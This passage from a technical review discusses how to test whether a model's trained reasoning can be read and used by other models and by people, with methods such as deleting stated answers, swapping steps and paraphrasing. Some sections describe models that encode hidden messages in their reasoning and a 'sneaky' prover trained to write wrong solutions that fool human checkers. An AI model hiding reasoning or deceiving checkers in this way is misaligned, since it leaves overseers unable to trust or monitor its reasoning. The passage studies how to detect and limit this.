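| Complete | 2.4 | 2.0 | 83% |
| Answer sentence deleted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |

Deleting the stated answer from the thought removes 1.9 of the 2.4 nats gained under the training reader and 1.6 of the 2.0 gained under the held-out reader, so most of the gain depended on that answer. If the target starts at a probability of 5%, the complete thought raises it to about 55% under the training reader, and the shortened thought raises it to only about 8%. Using the held-out reader without deleting the answer would not have revealed this, because its gain is about 80% of the training reader's with or without the answer.

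The steps may be correct and useful even if the remaining gain is small. The reader may be unable to finish a correct calculation in one pass. The steps may also have helped the policy find the answer, even though the reader needed only the result. To check whether they helped the policy, the developer can delete some steps before the policy states its answer, let it continue from there, and count how often it still gets the answer right.

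The answer can appear more than once in a thought, so deleting it takes some care. A thought about 47 × 86 might end with "3,760 + 282 = 4,042. The answer is 4,042." If the developer deletes only the last sentence, the reader can still copy the result from the sum. Deleting the whole sum also removes a reasoning step. The best choice here is to delete every copy of 4,042 and leave "3,760 + 282" for the reader to add.

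Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) applied this test to ordinary reasoning in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*. Five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters answered 100 questions that involved calculating a medical value from a patient's notes. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time when each used its own reasoning, and as much as 66% of the time when both were given the same reasoning. Agreement includes matching wrong answers, so the increase shows that the shared reasoning influenced the models, but not that it was correct.

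The team had OpenAI's o4-mini delete sentences that stated the answer before the readers saw the reasoning. The five readers averaged 41% correct with complete reasoning from the three strongest writers, and 37% to 39% without the answer sentences. The smallest reader depended more on those sentences. It got 10% right with no reasoning, about 39% with complete reasoning from the same three writers, and about 30% with the answer sentences removed. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be noise, but most of the benefit evidently didn't come from the answer sentences, unlike in the invented case above. Some results may have remained in lines of arithmetic, because the team told o4-mini to delete only answer sentences.

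### How models use a finished chain of reasoning

Other experiments suggest that small readers rely heavily on a stated answer, even when the steps contradict it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models GSM8K problems with worked solutions that ended in "The answer is" and a number. In one experiment, Garcia corrupted the steps, the final answer, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of two models then answered correctly.

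| Steps | Final answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

Corrupted steps hardly mattered when a correct answer followed them. Garcia concludes that models mainly take their answer from the stated one. The steps still have some influence, because in the last two rows correct steps kept the models from following a wrong answer in about a third of cases. In a similar test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer every time. Larger models did so less often, with Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) following it 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time. A developer who uses a small reader to save computing time therefore has more reason to remove stated answers before testing.

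The effect can also mislead researchers who corrupt parts of a thought to find out which ones matter. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the solutions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. With the answer sentence removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the last third had seemed essential mainly because it contained the answer.

The text that replaces the answer also affects the result. Garcia first replaced the deleted sentence with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then gave the negative of the right number in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence avoided this, but accuracy on undamaged solutions was still much lower than with the answer in place. The fixed words between a thought and the target could have similar effects, so a developer should check how the reader model responds to them.

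In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when reasoning first becomes useful to another model. They cut each piece of reasoning into ten parts and gave a weaker model the first part, then the first two, and so on. The weaker model had to answer immediately in one version of the test and could continue reasoning first in the other. Three open models wrote the reasoning and four weaker ones read it.

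The difference was large on AIME, where every answer is a whole number. When readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of first successes came after the correct answer had appeared in the text. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before it appeared. The same unfinished reasoning could therefore help a reader that was allowed to continue it and do almost nothing for one that had to answer immediately.

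The 88% overstates how much the reasoning helped, because it includes problems that the readers could have solved alone. They solved between 16% and 46% of these problems without help. The team also examined 494 cases where the reader had failed without help but succeeded before the answer appeared. About half of the texts in these cases gave a general approach, and about half gave concrete intermediate results. Another language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

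Other tasks gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy multiple-choice test, when readers had to answer immediately, 64% of first successes came before the answer appeared, probably because readers often knew or guessed it. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, such as who lives in which house. Readers that had to answer immediately first succeeded after seeing 83% of the parts on average, compared with 38% when they could continue reasoning.

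A frozen reader also has to answer immediately, so the likelihood gain on hard mathematics may depend mostly on whether the thought states the answer, even if its reasoning is excellent. A developer can measure the steps better by deleting the answer from the thought, letting a held-out reader continue from there, and subtracting the reader's success rate without the thought from its success rate with it.

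### Markovian Transformers

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained thoughts that other models could use without training a separate reader. The policy reads a question and writes a short thought. The same model then has to predict the answer from the thought alone, without the question. "Markovian" means that the prediction depends only on the current state, which here is the thought. The reward is

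$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(y \mid z) - \log p_0(y \mid z_0)$$

where $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $z_0$ is a thought written by that copy. The second term cancels within each group, like RLP's no-thought term.

This is a stronger form of self-scoring than RLP, because training also sends gradients through the reward, which directly improves the model as a reader. A KL penalty keeps the model's thoughts close to those of the original model.

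The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Thoughts could contain 100 tokens on GSM8K, and between 50 and 150 on the other tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent before training, after the standard method, and after two variations. One variation leaves the question visible to the model that predicts the answer. The other hides the question but doesn't send gradients through the reward.

| Task | Before | Standard method | Question visible | No gradient through the reward |
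|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 46.6 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 40.7 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU but made little difference on the other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K was higher when the model wasn't trained directly as a reader. But the reader in that variation isn't frozen, because it still shares weights with the writer.

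Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish within the length limit. In one printed example, the original model spends its whole thought on general advice about adding numbers and never adds any. The trained model adds the numbers one at a time, from "1 + 47 = 48" to "683 + 78 = 761", and writes "The answer is 761." In a GSM8K example, the trained model also reaches and states the answer, while the original stops after setting up an equation.

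#### What damaging the thoughts showed

The team damaged thoughts by deleting random tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, or cutting text from the beginning or the end. They compared how much this harmed the standard model and the one that could still see the question. On question answering, the standard model lost more accuracy than the other model, with an average difference of 25 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, 11 on SVAMP, 5 on GSM8K and 4 on MMLU. On addition, it lost slightly less.

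In another experiment, the models read 200 tokens of Wikipedia text, wrote a 50-token thought, and then predicted the next 100 tokens of the text. Damaging 20% of the thought lowered the standard model's log-probability by 0.24 nats more than the other model's, and damaging all of it lowered it by 0.98 nats more.

These results show that the standard model relies more on its thoughts, which the design nearly guarantees, since a model that can't see the question has little else to use. They don't show whether it relies on the steps or on a stated answer. On GSM8K, cutting text from the end produced the largest difference between the two models, 10.5 points, compared with 4.4 for cutting from the beginning. This would be expected if the thoughts end with their answer, but later steps may also matter more.

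#### What transfer to GPT-2 can show

Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's GSM8K thoughts to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As Llama's reward rose during training, its thoughts also became more useful to these three models. The team argues that the thoughts must contain reasoning in natural language, because GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message.

The first half of this argument is reasonable, and transfer to three other model families is good evidence that the thoughts don't depend entirely on a private code. But GPT-2 can benefit from the thoughts without using any of the reasoning, just by copying the number after "The answer is". Training made correct answers in the thoughts more common, so GPT-2's score would have risen even if the steps had no effect on its predictions. GPT-2 is also particularly unsuited to evaluating the steps because it is bad at arithmetic.

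The thoughts in the printed examples are clear and correct, so the conclusion may well be right, but transfer to GPT-2 isn't good evidence for it. A much better test would have been to score the thoughts with the other models after removing the stated answers, but the paper reports no such scores.

The same results also weaken the practical case for freezing the reader, which may add little protection under similar training conditions. The writer and reader trained together, and by the symmetry argument, nothing in the likelihood reward kept their language readable to other models. Yet the thoughts helped other readers more and more. The KL penalty, runs of only about 10 hours and the small number of trainable weights probably all contributed. The writer could also easily earn a high reward by stating the answer, without a private code. A small private component could still exist, because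 other readers' rising scores don't show how much of Llama's gain carried over to them.

### Deleting, altering and rewording the steps

After removing the stated answers, the developer can test individual steps. Changing a step reveals more than deleting it. Deletion shows whether the reader's prediction depends on that step, but the prediction may get worse only because the text no longer makes sense.

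Suppose a thought about 47 × 86 gives the partial products 3,760 and 282 but not the total. The developer changes 282 to 292 and compares the reader's probabilities for 4,042 and 4,052 before and after the change. If the reader adds the numbers in the thought, probability should move from 4,042 to 4,052. If both become less likely, the change has probably just disrupted the reader's predictions. If 4,042 stays as likely as before, the reader isn't using that step.

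Garcia recommends first checking how well the model answers without any reasoning, since a model that can answer correctly without it will seem unaffected by errors in it. Researchers should also damage each part of the text in turn instead of drawing conclusions from one position.

Rewording tests whether the gain depends on meaning or on particular words. Another model paraphrases each thought without access to the target, and the training reader scores the new version. If the gain comes from a trigger that depends on exact wording, paraphrasing should remove most of it. If the gain stays the same, the useful content probably survived the paraphrase.

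Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested paraphrasing on text that contained a code. They trained language models to encode intermediate steps in ways people couldn't understand, which improved the models' performance. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best codes to 3 bits of information per kilobyte of text.

A kilobyte is about 1,000 characters of English, or fewer than 200 words. Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which needs about 10 bits, so a short thought could hardly convey one this way. But a choice between A, B, C and D needs only 2 bits, so a hidden message could still convey the answer to a multiple-choice question at that limit.

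*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used paraphrasing to look for codes in ordinary reasoning. The researchers paraphrased the beginning of each chain of reasoning, let the model continue, and checked whether it still reached its original answer. If the original wording contained a hidden message, paraphrasing only the beginning should have destroyed the message and forced the model to start again. Paraphrasing more of the text should then not have made the original answer more likely. On most tasks, however, the original answer became steadily more likely as the paraphrase covered more of the text. The paper concludes that any encoded reasoning wasn't an important source of accuracy. This is reassuring about ordinary models, but they weren't trained to improve another model's predictions.

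A stated answer survives paraphrasing almost perfectly, so the developer should remove it first. A code based on which facts the policy mentions, or in what order, survives just as well. A capable paraphraser can also add missing steps or correct mistakes, as the summarizer in *CoT-X* may have done. A weak paraphraser reduces this risk but is more likely to introduce errors by accident. The developer can estimate the effect of such errors by also paraphrasing solutions written by people. If both kinds of text lose 0.2 nats, the developer has little reason to suspect the trained thoughts. If the trained thoughts lose 1.5 nats and the human solutions lose 0.2, the thoughts' original wording probably affected the score in an unusual way.

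Thoughts that pass all these tests may still be hard for people to read. Unreadable prompts can work on several models, and the experiments on optimised prompts didn't test whether such prompts still work after paraphrasing. The paraphraser is also a language model, so it might turn unreadable text into clear English. The gain would then remain, even though people couldn't have used the original. Comparing the thought with its paraphrase would reveal this.

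### Asking people to use the thoughts

A direct test of readability is to give people a task that a good thought would make much easier. For example, one group could have two minutes to solve a mathematics problem using a thought with its stated answer removed. Other groups would instead get no thought, a thought from the policy before training, or a solution written by a person. The developer would compare how many problems each group solved.

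A study with people must be fairly large. If they solve 60% of problems with one kind of thought and 70% with another, the study needs about 350 attempts with each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Running more held-out readers takes far less effort, so it makes sense to leave the study with people until last.

Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured how well people can check a model's reasoning. On school mathematics problems, they found that training a model only to get answers right could make its solutions harder to follow. In their alternative, a small verifier model learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts.

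As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This is the strongest evidence that writing for a small model can also make text more useful to people. However, Kirchner and Chen retrained the verifiers in rounds instead of keeping them frozen. The verifiers also judged whether a solution was right instead of predicting a known target.

People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so training against a small model can also teach a writer to deceive people. A test of trained thoughts should therefore include some that lead to wrong answers. If people accept these as readily as thoughts that lead to correct answers, the thoughts may be easy to read but don't help anyone check the reasoning.

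*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses the loss of accuracy that can come with making solutions easier to check. It trains one model to solve problems and a second to translate the solutions into a form that a weaker verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without a loss of accuracy, and proves that the translation is faithful to the original solution at the game's equilibrium. A policy trained with a frozen reader might benefit from the same division, since it could solve problems in any notation and leave the explanation to another model. People would then read the translation instead of the original thought, so they would depend on the translator being faithful.

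#### Ratings are a weaker substitute

Asking people whether a thought seems clear is easier than measuring whether they can use it. BOW's developers similarly had judges compare thoughts. Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate medical calculations rather than perform them, because many lacked the expertise to do so.

Reasoning that led different models to the same answer generally got better ratings, but the study compared only four sources of reasoning, so this is weak evidence. For the two sources that were ordinary models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, usefulness to other models didn't predict how clear people found the text. With stated answers removed, other models got 39% of answers right using reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B and 38% using reasoning from DAPO-Qwen-32B. But people rated the steps from DAPO-Qwen-32B 1.16 points clearer on a five-point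 scale.

The other two sources used a method related to the surprisal penalty. Two models proposed candidates for each sentence, and a third selected the candidate to which it assigned the lowest surprisal. Both combinations used QwQ-32B as a writer. The combination with DAPO-Qwen-32B as the other writer and GPT-OSS-20B as the selector got the best ratings. When those two models swapped roles, the ratings were little better than for GPT-OSS-20B alone. Which models wrote the sentences seems to have mattered more than which model selected them, though two combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

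Models can also do the rating. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides separate 0 to 4 scales for legibility and coverage. Legibility means the user could follow the text, even if the reasoning is wrong or irrelevant. Coverage means the text contains all the steps a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same result. "The answer is 4,042" on its own would score well on legibility and badly on coverage, so using both scales is more informative than using legibility alone.

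Models trained to score answers for general quality aren't a good substitute either. Roytburg and colleagues compared the scores from three such models with how much each piece of reasoning helped weaker models. On 1,761 problems that every writer had solved, they found almost no relationship.

### The missing comparison with self-scoring

No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy once with self-scoring and once with a frozen reader and compared how readable the thoughts were, so the effect of freezing the reader on a language model's thoughts is unknown. The closest comparison is still the one by Lazaridou and colleagues, which involved short descriptions of pictures.

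*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL, the closest work with reasoning models. A policy writes its reasoning and an answer. REMUL cuts the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each partial version to three other models, called listeners, which continue it. The policy earns a reward each time a listener reaches the policy's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The listeners never see the last quarter of the reasoning, so stating the answer only there doesn't help the policy, but it could still earn the reward by stating the answer early.

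The team trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and tested whether their reasoning acknowledged the influence of a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A". When trained with the listeners' reward alone, the models mentioned hints that had changed their answers more often, by an average of 4.1 and 3.7 percentage points, but their accuracy fell by 3.2 and 2.2 points. Separately fine-tuning the models on correct answers restored accuracy and kept part of the increase in hint mentions. Another model rated the resulting reasoning as more legible.

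One variation of REMUL used copies of the policy as listeners instead of different models. Accuracy and the faithfulness measures improved less, which supports using readers from other families. But REMUL rewards agreement, not the likelihood of a known target, and no human or held-out readers tested how usable the text was. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a frozen reader produces more readable thoughts than self-scoring.

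A fairly simple direct comparison would start two runs with the same policy, data, reward formula and KL penalty. The current policy would score its own thoughts in one run, and a frozen copy of the starting policy would score them in the other. The readers would be identical at first, so a difference between the two setups that persisted across repeated runs would come from freezing. The developer would then remove stated answers from both sets of thoughts, score the thoughts with unrelated readers and ask people to use them. Long runs would give a private code more time to develop, and targets too long to write out in a thought would reduce the incentive to state the answer.

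A third run should reward only correct answers, because that kind of training can make reasoning more useful to other models even without a frozen reader. Pal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct this way on medical calculations. Its reasoning led five other models to the right answer 25% of the time before training and 44% afterwards. When they trained a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, agreement among the models reading its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. If a run with a frozen reader produced similar improvements, comparing it with the third run would show whether the reader had contributed to them.
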